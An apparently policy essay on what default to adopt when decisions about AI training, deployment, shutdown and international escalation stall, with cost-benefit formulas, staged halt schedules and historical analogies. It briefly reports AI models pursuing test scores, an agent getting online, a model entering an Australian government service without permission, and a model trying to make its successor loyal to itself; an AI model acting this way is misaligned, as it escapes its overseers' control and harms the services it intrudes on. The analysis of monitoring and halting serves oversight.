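A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips, collecting data or thinking of better methods. When the pause ends, they could use all of this at once and make a much larger jump than usual. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" for this reason.

In the earlier example from Anthropic's safety policy, more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective each year. If both kept improving at that rate during a pause, the first training run after a six-week pause could be about 1.3 times as effective as the last run before it. It could be 3 times as effective after a six-month pause and 81 times as effective after a two-year pause.

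A pause would remove the intermediate models, which give researchers a chance to notice a problem while it is still small. It wouldn't create extra capability, because developers who never paused would have reached the same levels at least as soon. The figures are also probably too high, because a pause would stop some of the experiments that lead developers to many of their better methods, and buyers might order fewer chips.

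A gradual restart would restore the intermediate models. After a six-month pause, a developer could cover the threefold gap in four steps of about 1.3 times each and test the model after every step. Competition would tempt companies to skip steps, so someone would have to enforce them. If an international agreement collapsed suddenly, there might be no one to enforce them, which is why the AI Futures Project worries more about long international pauses than short domestic ones.

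Making companies use their chips to serve customers during the pause would keep every chip in use, but companies could still accumulate more chips, stockpile training data, and find cheaper ways to run their models. The longer the pause, the more it matters whether the rules cover chips and research as well as training.

A pause can also come too early. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time will be most valuable once AI can do most AI research, because the danger will be greater then and the AI will be more useful for safety work. Its members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding range from 2027 to 2030. Some think a sharp slowdown now would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit. They all support trying a moderate slowdown now, so that governments and companies know how to manage a stricter one later.

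### Stopping without losing the evidence

Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an intruder or an AI agent was doing. Halting a model can also warn an attacker, such as someone misusing it through a stolen account, who may then delete their files or move to another service before investigators identify them.

Computer security staff have dealt with this problem for years. US government guidance from 2012 describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and destroys the data on the computer if it gets no answer, so disconnecting the computer would trigger the damage. But the guidance also warns that leaving an intruder connected gives them time to break into other systems.

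An AI developer might sensibly start by cutting the model's access to the internet and other systems, then copy its logs and the contents of memory, and then stop it. If the model is attacking somebody, the developer can't delay cutting its access. Deleting the weights should usually come last, if at all, because researchers may need them to find out what went wrong.

There is little evidence that stopping an AI suddenly has caused this problem. After OpenAI stopped its models in July 2026, enough evidence survived for two outside groups to publish their own analyses. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the models had been pursuing a high test score rather than a longer-term scheme. The argument supports a written shutdown procedure and perhaps a delay of minutes or hours, but not another month of training.

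### The case for being able to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks these risks are small compared with the risk of carrying on. It argues that AI may soon outperform the best human experts at everything, and that nobody can reliably control such a system or test whether its aims are safe. If it escaped human control, people might have no second chance. MIRI thinks continuing on the current path would probably lead to human extinction.

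If this is right, most of the arguments against halting carry much less weight, because customers can recover from an outage and a company can regain a lost lead, but extinction is permanent. Purely as an example, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% if the US slows down as much as it can while staying ahead of China. Somebody who put the danger at 1% could reasonably worry more about the harm a halt would do.

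MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 proposal for an international "off switch" separates the ability to halt AI from the decision to do so. Building the ability means tracking advanced chips, agreeing on which activities to ban, and setting up ways to detect and punish violations. This could take years, so MIRI wants governments to begin before they agree that a halt is necessary. People who worry mainly about terrorism or war could also support building this ability. Tracking chips is practical now because few companies can make the most advanced ones, but it would become harder if more companies learned to make them.

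MIRI favours a long-term halt, which it says must be global and enforceable. This answers much of the argument about rivals, because they would have to stop too. MIRI also wants to restrict the publication of more efficient training methods and steer key researchers towards safer work, so that fewer ideas accumulate during the halt. MIRI would probably still allow specialised AI, such as systems for biology and medicine. It accepts that a short pause could begin in one country, but thinks an international one would be safer.

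Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a simpler proposal at a *New York Times* conference in November 2026. He called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Companies could keep selling access to existing models and training specialised ones, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would use the time to make their models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was necessary.

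Hendrycks's proposal almost completely avoids dependence, and it lets defenders and safety researchers keep the models they already have. The remaining dangers are that other countries will continue or that developers will jump ahead when the pause ends.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance needed depends on what the ban covers. The largest runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of data centres. If better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, Hodak's objection would become much stronger. MIRI's proposed limits on research would also restrict what scientists may publish, which is a serious drawback even if no one monitors private computers.

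The international relations researcher Muhammad Amir doubts that even the leading powers could trust each other to halt AI. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that inspectors can't check an AI model the way they check a nuclear reactor, and that each country would fear the other was cheating. He points out that after the US restricted China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was soon making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. But China had never agreed to those restrictions, so the case is better evidence about sanctions than about an agreement with inspections. Amir prefers rules that benefit each country even if the other breaks them, such as human control over lethal weapons, but those rules wouldn't stop a company from losing control of a model it was training.

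Amodei considers a halt or pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. An enforceable global halt would address the first, but he doesn't expect one to be achievable. A pause that kept existing models in service would preserve some of the benefits but delay any new treatments that only better models could find.

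Amodei and MIRI are closer on the ability to halt AI than their language suggests. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block individual training runs, and he has delayed one of Anthropic's own. They disagree more deeply about whether developers can learn to control much more capable AI while building it. Amodei thinks they can if they slow down, whereas MIRI thinks they need to stop until the science is far better. The arguments about outages, lost evidence and access for researchers don't settle that disagreement, because a halt could be designed to avoid most of those harms.

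## Which default is safer for training and for deployment?

When a decision stalls, the safer default is usually not to start a new training run, release a new model or give a model more access. A run already under way should also stop unless the stall is very short. The main exception is a model that people already rely on, because withdrawing it can also do harm. These are judgements rather than research findings, and they depend on how likely and serious the harm is, how long the stall lasts and what would be lost by stopping.

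### Comparing a stop with carrying on

Stopping is better than continuing when:

(p − q) × D × L > c × L + s

- **p** is the weekly chance of irreversible harm if the activity continues.
- **q** is the weekly chance of that harm if the activity stops. It is rarely zero, since rivals and existing models can still do damage.
- **D** is the size of the harm, in the same units as the costs.
- **L** is the length of the stall in weeks.
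- **c** is the weekly cost of stopping, such as idle chips or lost service.
- **s** is the one-off cost of stopping, such as lost work and the effort of restarting.

The left side is the harm that a stop prevents on average, and the right side is the loss it causes. The formula is simplified and the numbers that follow are invented, so a real company can't use them to decide what to do.

Suppose one unit is $1 million, with p = 0.5%, q = 0.1%, D = 1,000, c = 2 and s = 6. Each week, a stop avoids $4 million of expected harm and costs $2 million, a net gain of $2 million. The one-off cost of $6 million takes three weeks to recover, so stopping is better if the stall lasts longer than that. In general, the break-even time is s ÷ ((p − q) × D − c). If (p − q) × D is no more than c, stopping is never better.

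The table changes one value at a time and gives the new break-even time:

| Value changed | If it halves | If it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of harm if work continues | Stopping never wins | 6 days |
| q, the chance of harm if work stops | 2.4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| D, the size of the harm | Stopping never wins | 1 week |
| c, the weekly cost | 2 weeks | Stopping never wins |
| s, the one-off cost | 1.5 weeks | 6 weeks |

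In this example, p matters most. If p fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, stopping would never be the better default, and no test of an AI model can reliably distinguish between those two figures.

Nobody knows p or q well. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of an AI takeover over 1.5 years, spread evenly across the weeks and three leading companies, comes to about 0.6% per company per week. Someone who put the total at 1% would get about 0.004%, more than 100 times lower. A board can't settle a disagreement that wide in the week before a deadline.

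Past incidents don't help much in estimating D either. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the harm to the victims and doesn't indicate how bad a worse incident would be.

If the harm is human extinction, D is far greater than 1,000. At D = 1,000,000, a gap of 0.004 percentage points between p and q is worth $40 million a week, or 20 times the weekly cost of stopping. Even a very low estimate of the danger then supports stopping, provided that stopping lowers the chance of harm. It might not if a less careful rival carried on, because q could then be as high as p or higher. For harms this large, the size of p therefore matters less than whether q is smaller.

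Companies have more control over c and s. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers should plan for pauses by lining up other projects for the freed chips and avoid promising release dates. In the example, halving c reduces the break-even time to two weeks. With no one-off cost, stopping is better from the first day.

### What the formula leaves out

A pause may only postpone the danger. A run with ten risky weeks left still has ten left after a three-week pause. The pause avoids harm only if somebody uses the time to make the run safer, or learns enough to cancel it. If the board spends those weeks repeating the same argument, it incurs c and s and only delays the danger.

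The default can also change how long the stall lasts. Suppose a stop puts pressure on the directors who want to continue, and the board settles its argument in two weeks. By the formula, the stop was a mistake, because two weeks is less than three. But if the run had continued, those directors might have let the argument go on for six weeks. A hold can instead prolong the stall.

The weekly chance of harm, p, may also rise during a stall. A model usually becomes more capable as it trains, so an estimate of p from the first week may be too low by the fourth.

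### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

Waiting has extra value when a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more before they have to take it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea, which economists call quasi-option value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They wrote about natural land, which people can leave alone this year and still develop next year, but can't restore once they have developed it.

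Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing it would bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and do harm worth 100 if it is dangerous. Publishing today is then worth 1.2 on average (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100), which is better than never publishing. But suppose a month of testing would establish whether the model is dangerous, and the delay does harm worth 1. The company would then publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 8.2 on average (0.92 × 10 − 1). Even if the test detected only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 4.2.

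A company should still take an irreversible step in some cases. If the month's delay cost more than 8, publishing at once would be better even with a perfect test. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the theory against a critic but agreed that immediate development is sometimes right. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead, but people still have to weigh the remaining benefits against the costs.

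According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if people can't learn what they need to know by waiting. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A government that delays spending on climate change keeps its money for now, but the planet continues to warm. Similarly, a company that holds back a model that can find software flaws may give attackers time to exploit those flaws.

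The extra value of waiting may also be small compared with more basic uncertainties. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that this extra value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. If AI is similar, a board should put more effort into estimating p and D than into refining its estimate of the value of a delay.

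The argument for waiting weakens when people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. AI training is partly like this, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But an exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field, and a developer can similarly start with a small training run, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

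### Five choices

A hold is worth having only if it removes enough of the danger. In the earlier example, carrying on for four weeks has an expected loss of 20, and a four-week stop has an expected loss of 18, including the harm that may still happen. Suppose a hold cuts the weekly chance of harm to 0.2% but adds a loss of 1 at the start and 1 each week. Its total expected loss over four weeks is then 13, lower than either alternative. If it cuts the chance only to 0.4%, its total is 21, the highest of the three.

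The table applies this reasoning to five common choices. The last column is a judgement, and the facts discussed below could change it.

| Choice | Stop | Hold | Proceed | Safer default in a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Cancel the start and give the chips other work | Prepare and run small tests, but don't start | Start on the planned date | Hold |
| Continuing a run | Save a checkpoint and stop | Finish the current stage with no extra chips or tools | Carry on as planned | A short hold, then stop |
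| Giving a model more access inside the company | Remove the access it already has | Keep its present access and add none | Grant the new access | Hold, or stop if its present access caused the alarm |
| Releasing a new model | Release nothing and end outside testing | Let existing testers continue, but don't release it | Launch on the planned date | Hold |
| Withdrawing a model in use | Take it offline | Serve existing users, with no new users or features | Keep it and expand as planned | Hold with risky functions off, then move users to a substitute |

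**Starting a run.** Waiting to start interrupts no work, so s is close to zero. But waiting may not slow AI progress much if other research continues. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The main benefit may be extra time to secure the weights before there is a finished model to steal. Starting on schedule would be safer if defenders needed the model urgently, or if a much less careful rival was about to take the lead.

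The safer default for a training run depends mostly on whether the model can act outside the training system. A few more days of pretraining without tools may add little danger, so it is reasonable to let the run continue briefly. A reinforcement-learning run with internet access should stop at once if the model has tried to escape its limits.

Directors may resist a stop for fear that the run will never resume. After an agent got online in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to restart the run and planned a new one with more alignment measures, according to a Chinese-language report, Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If a company abandons a run because of the model's behaviour, the cost of replacing it shouldn't count in s, because the company would have had the same reason to abandon the run if it had continued.

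When a decision about giving a model more access stalls, the safer default is to withhold the access. The company already works without it, so waiting usually does little harm, while extra tools and network access may greatly increase the damage a model can do. Anthropic applies this default by blocking most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters unless somebody allows it, according to Fortune (2026).

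Access to AI research may matter even more. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company applied it throughout the period of rapid progress. Both delays are much longer than the few days gained from the six-week pretraining delay. Both estimates are medians from very wide ranges and come from a group that wants AI development to slow down.

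A hold isn't enough if the model has misused its existing access. Granting access may be the better default if the model needs it for a closely monitored safety test or to repair a flaw that attackers are using.

Waiting to release a new model is most valuable before a company publishes the weights, because it can't take them back. Waiting is less valuable before an API launch, which the company can reverse. A test result due next week strengthens the case for waiting. If nobody expects to learn anything more, further delay has no value and the board should decide on the evidence it has. If defenders need the model, the company could release it only to a small group of them.

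**Withdrawing a model.** Taking a model offline can raise q as well as c, because people may come to harm without it. The board needs to know who relies on the model and whether an older one can replace it. If a substitute is ready, withdrawing the model does little harm. If the model is helping attackers or acting on its own, the company should disable the dangerous functions immediately, even if some users are worse off.

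Models that only staff use are easier to withdraw. The AI Futures Project considers a case where a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model instead of to humans. Slowing down would help, but the group thinks the company should stop using the model until good safeguards are in place. This would slow the engineers, but customers could keep using other models.

### Starting with a hold and ending with a stop

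A staged default moves from a mild response to a stronger one as a stall continues. It is useful because the board rarely knows at the start whether an argument will last two hours or two months.

Someone who doesn't know how many days they will ski faces a similar problem, because renting skis is cheaper than buying them only if the holiday is short. A well-known rule is to rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buy. This never costs more than twice what the skier would have paid if they had known the length of the holiday.

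In the worked example, carrying on adds a loss of 2 a week compared with stopping, while stopping brings a one-off loss of 6. Under the same rule, the board carries on for three weeks and then stops. Its extra loss is at most 12 on average, compared with 6 for a board that knew from the start that the stall would be long.

Three weeks is too long to wait before stopping most training runs, because a run that saves regular checkpoints loses little work when it stops. If s were 0.5, the rule would stop the run in less than two days. The rule also treats harm as building up at a steady weekly rate. A disaster happens all at once, so a board that fears one has a reason to stop sooner.

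OpenAI already uses a staged default, in which work pauses if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, so a model could continue for about an hour after detection. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it watches.

Fortune describes a similar tool at Anthropic that acts in the opposite order. It blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. Ending one task causes very little disruption, so it makes sense to stop first and investigate afterwards. Halting an entire run is more disruptive, which may justify a quick check beforehand.

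The six-member board could adopt a longer schedule, such as this invented one:

| Time since the missed deadline | Training run | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Cut internet access and tools, and add no chips | Turn off risky functions and add no users |
| After 24 hours | Save a checkpoint and stop | Move users to an older model where it can do the job |
| After two weeks | Stay stopped while an outside tester reports | Withdraw the model from everyone who has a workable substitute |

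Each step should happen automatically, and the board should need a vote to delay it. If the board had to vote for each step, a deadlock would leave the company in the mildest stage. The last stage also shouldn't be so severe that most directors would accept almost any offer to avoid it. If the first sign of danger is serious enough, the company should skip the hold and stop the run.

### How the published proposals compare

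Under coordinated pausing, developers may proceed until a model fails a test. They would then stop similar work together and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett find one version particularly promising, in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and nobody may resume without the auditor's permission. They suggest that the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for avoiding a pause.

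Under this plan, a stall keeps work stopped if the auditor can't decide whether the danger has gone, but lets work continue if the auditor can't decide whether a model has failed. The developers could prevent the second outcome by treating a late or unclear test as a failed one, though they would then pause more often for harmless models. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question assumed that somebody had detected the danger, so the answers don't show support for pausing when a test is unclear.

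The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States begins with a stop and relaxes it in stages. Companies would first have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The government would then choose one of two looser rules:

- Companies could use about 5% of their computing power to improve AI capabilities, with at least 70% going to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish.
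- Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

In the final stage, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company and the government would enforce a limit. The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, or about 0.23% a week. The group calls this "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If officials were late setting up a stage, companies would presumably remain under the previous one. In a stall, that makes the plan safer than coordinated pausing, but a slow government could prolong the stop for years.

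Lifland now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The group has also moved away from case-by-case safety assessments for now. The Associated Press reports that Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under his plan, a company could keep training during a dispute over whether a model had passed a threshold, unless the law said otherwise.

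Anthropic also proposed a collective pause in June 2026. As Fudan University summarises it, leading developers in several countries would stop together, but only if they could verify that the others had stopped. Training continues by default until they all agree, so one reluctant company or government can block the pause.

Companies could make such agreements easier by disclosing in advance what they will do if their own decisions stall. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would name a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it, and a company that failed to act might lose a deposit. The paper warns that false alarms would damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms would let harm build up. A company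 could include a staged default in its plan. A rival able to read the plan would then know whether a deadlock would stop the company's training, and might be more willing to stop its own.

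## Which default is safer when the choice is whether to escalate?

When a decision stalls, a warning should usually go out by default, but an attack should not. The defaults differ because a needless warning wastes some time and may embarrass the sender, while a needless attack can kill people and start a war. Economic sanctions fall between the two, and governments have already made some of them automatic.

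### Warnings that go out unless someone stops them

The law sets deadlines for some warnings. In California, frontier AI developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under European data-protection law, companies must report a leak of personal data within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Managers who are still arguing about the risk after three days haven't shown that it is low, so they should report the leak.

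These deadlines still rely on somebody to send the report, and a company in deadlock may miss them. Software could send it instead. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and then no movement, it sounds an alarm, counts down for 30 seconds and calls the emergency services unless the wearer cancels. A developer could handle a serious alarm about a model the same way. The software might notify the head of safety at once, the board after two hours and the regulator after 24 hours. Cancelling the countdown should take two people from different teams and a written reason, so that one reluctant manager can't stop it alone.

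The countdown should start with the first automatic alarm, because staff can take weeks to agree that something serious has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the Australian government didn't hear about the incident until September, as Information Age reported, so for about three months it couldn't check for itself whether anyone had accessed those records.

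### What false alarms cost

Suppose a false notice wastes $50,000 of staff time, and a true one prevents $50 million of damage. Sending a notice is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. But if a company sent notices at exactly that level of risk, 999 in every 1,000 would be false, and the regulator might stop reading them. If false alarms reduced the chance that the regulator acts on a true notice from 90% to 50%, each true notice would prevent $20 million less damage on average.

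Automatic emergency calls have had this problem. In the winter of 2022–23, phones and watches mistook skiers' falls for car crashes and sent dispatchers in Colorado large numbers of false calls. Grading the notices by strength would help. Weak ones could go on a list that somebody reads each morning, and only strong ones would wake an official at night.

Public warnings need stronger evidence because people act on them immediately. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was coming, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. A countdown that triggers escalation by default suits a private notice to a regulator much better than a public warning.

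### The US–China channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American statement uses "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

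Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US-China channel as a direct way to send prompt alerts about serious incidents, but by the middle of that month neither government had published a threshold for alerts, named who would staff the channel or explained what should follow an alert. An official who hesitates therefore sends no alert by default, and breaks no published rule.

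Silence between rival governments can be dangerous. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. If the US government says nothing for three days, the Chinese government may conclude that the US sent it.

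The Soviet Union waited about two days to announce the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and did so only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty that requires countries to report such accidents to one another. The United States and China could similarly list events that they must always report to each other, such as one country's model entering the other's computers without permission. The list should be short, because a false report to a rival can reveal a weakness or look like cover for a deliberate attack.

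A government can pass on only what it knows, and Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the data on AI failures. A fast channel between governments is of little use if the company that lost control of the model is still debating whether to tell its own government.

### When leaders can't decide on force

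During the Cold War, nuclear planners worried that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before they could order a response. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether its links to the leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the leaders were silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles while flying over the country. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

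In Britain, each new prime minister writes the same "letter of last resort" to the commanders of all four nuclear-armed submarines, who may open it only if an attack has destroyed the British government. By most accounts, the letter can tell them to retaliate, to hold back, to use their own judgement or to put themselves under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

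Perimeter works like a dead-man switch, except that when leaders go silent, it passes the decision to somebody else. Britain's system instead uses a decision the prime minister made earlier. Neither system lets a machine launch missiles alone. Both are for leaders who are dead or out of reach, which is a much stronger reason to act without them than disagreement, because ministers who are evenly split can still change their minds.

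### Does automatic retaliation prevent attacks?

A surprise attack on a country's leaders makes sense only if it is likely to prevent retaliation. If an attacker would gain 10 without retaliation and lose 100 with it, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below about 9%. A system that makes retaliation nearly certain therefore removes the reason to attack. Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made Soviet leaders less hasty, because they could wait out an uncertain warning knowing that the country could respond even if they were killed.

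However, an automatic threat can deter only people who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The system may have calmed Soviet leaders, but it probably did not deter American ones.

The main objection to automatic retaliation is that it can turn an error into an attack. American warning computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks three times between November 1979 and June 1980, once because of a training exercise and twice because of a faulty chip. Each time, people checked other sensors and found no attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false warning. A rule of launching missiles on a satellite warning could have started a nuclear war. Perimeter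 would not have launched on that warning, because it waited for explosions on the ground.

### How sanctions on Iran returned by default

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal. Normally a Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions.

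The negotiators solved this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions returned (United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015)). Britain, France or the United States could each bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China, which wanted it to pass, could not use their vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning.

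| Day | Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notified the Council of a breach |
| 10 | 7 September | If no member had proposed a resolution by now, the Council's president had to |
| 22 | 19 September | A resolution to continue the relief failed, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 29 | 26 September | A six-month extension failed by the same count |
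| 30 | 27 September | The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time |

Both resolutions fell five votes short of the nine required, so nobody needed a veto. The returning sanctions included an arms embargo, an asset freeze and bans on enriching uranium and testing ballistic missiles, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

The deadline also gave the Europeans bargaining power. Britain told the Council that they had offered to extend the deal if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but the Europeans wanted more. The threat also had a drawback, because Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat a return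 of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal.

Someone still has to enforce an automatic penalty. The mechanism is usually called "snapback", and Russia told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025)). Russia has since argued that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

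The sanctions were supposed to bring back a panel of experts to report violations, but appointing its members required consensus. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council went a year without agreeing on anyone. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members supported it. The negotiators had removed the Russian and Chinese vetoes over the sanctions but not over the monitoring. Individual countries could still enforce the sanctions, and the European Union restored its own.

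### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. A rival that expected this would have less reason to race.

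MIRI objects that governments would have to spot a threatening project before it became dangerous, and that sabotage could lead to war. Even if the threat of sabotage ended the race for strategic advantage, countries might still build dangerous systems to make money. MIRI suggests that agreements letting each side monitor the other's projects could help, as arms-control treaties have for nuclear weapons.

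Because the proposal relies on governments deciding to attack, a rival might gamble that they would still be arguing when its model was finished. That risk is the strongest argument for making sabotage automatic. But Perimeter was built to detect explosions that had already happened, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm, so it would have to be triggered by a forecast. Even with access to Anthropic's own data, METR and Anthropic couldn't be sure whether the company had crossed one of its thresholds, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less.

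In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This seems to rule out an AI system that chooses to attack on its own, but "involved" could mean approving each attack or only switching on a system months earlier. Voice of America also found no mention of the agreement in the written statements after the talks.

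### How reliable would detection have to be?

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each month that a rival has a dangerous AI project. A detection system catches 99% of dangerous projects and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other months. Because harmless months are so much more common, only about 9% of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

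The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how burdensome the response is. The table keeps the invented chance of danger and the 99% detection rate, and assumes the response would prevent all the harm from a real danger.

| Response | Cost, as a share of the harm it would prevent | Share of alarms that must be real | Most false alarms it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 1% | 1% | One every 10 months |
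| Sanctions that can be lifted | 10% | 10% | One every 9 years |
| Limited attack | 50% | 50% | One every 84 years |
| Attack that risks a major war | 90% | 90% | One every 757 years |

American missile-warning computers gave three false alarms in seven months. At best they would have met the first of these standards, and in 1980 they would have met none. No one can calculate a false-alarm rate for detecting dangerous AI projects, because no one has a record of detecting them. A government could make its alarms more reliable by requiring two detection systems to agree. If each gave false alarms in 1% of months and their errors were unrelated, about 91% of joint alarms would be real. But two agencies that rely on the same informant can make the same mistake.

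Automatic force would therefore need to be triggered by a physical event, confirmed by independent sensors with a long record of very few errors. Forecasts of what an AI model might soon do fall far short of that standard. Even with good sensors, the accused country should have time to show that the alarm is false, and a bombing raid on a timer may not allow that.

### Penalties that a treaty could trigger

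Sanctions are better suited to automatic rules because governments can lift them after a mistake. An AI treaty could copy the Iranian arrangement. If inspectors reported a breach, exports of advanced chips to the accused country would stop after 30 days unless the members voted to continue them. The 2015 resolution also had two features that limit the damage from a false accusation: it allowed the complaining country to halt the countdown by reporting that the problem had been solved, and it protected contracts signed before the sanctions returned.

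The treaty's trigger would need to be a breach that inspectors can observe. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A more practical trigger might be an undeclared data centre or a refusal to admit inspectors. Either would show that a country has broken the rules but not that its AI is dangerous, which is another reason to respond with sanctions instead of force.

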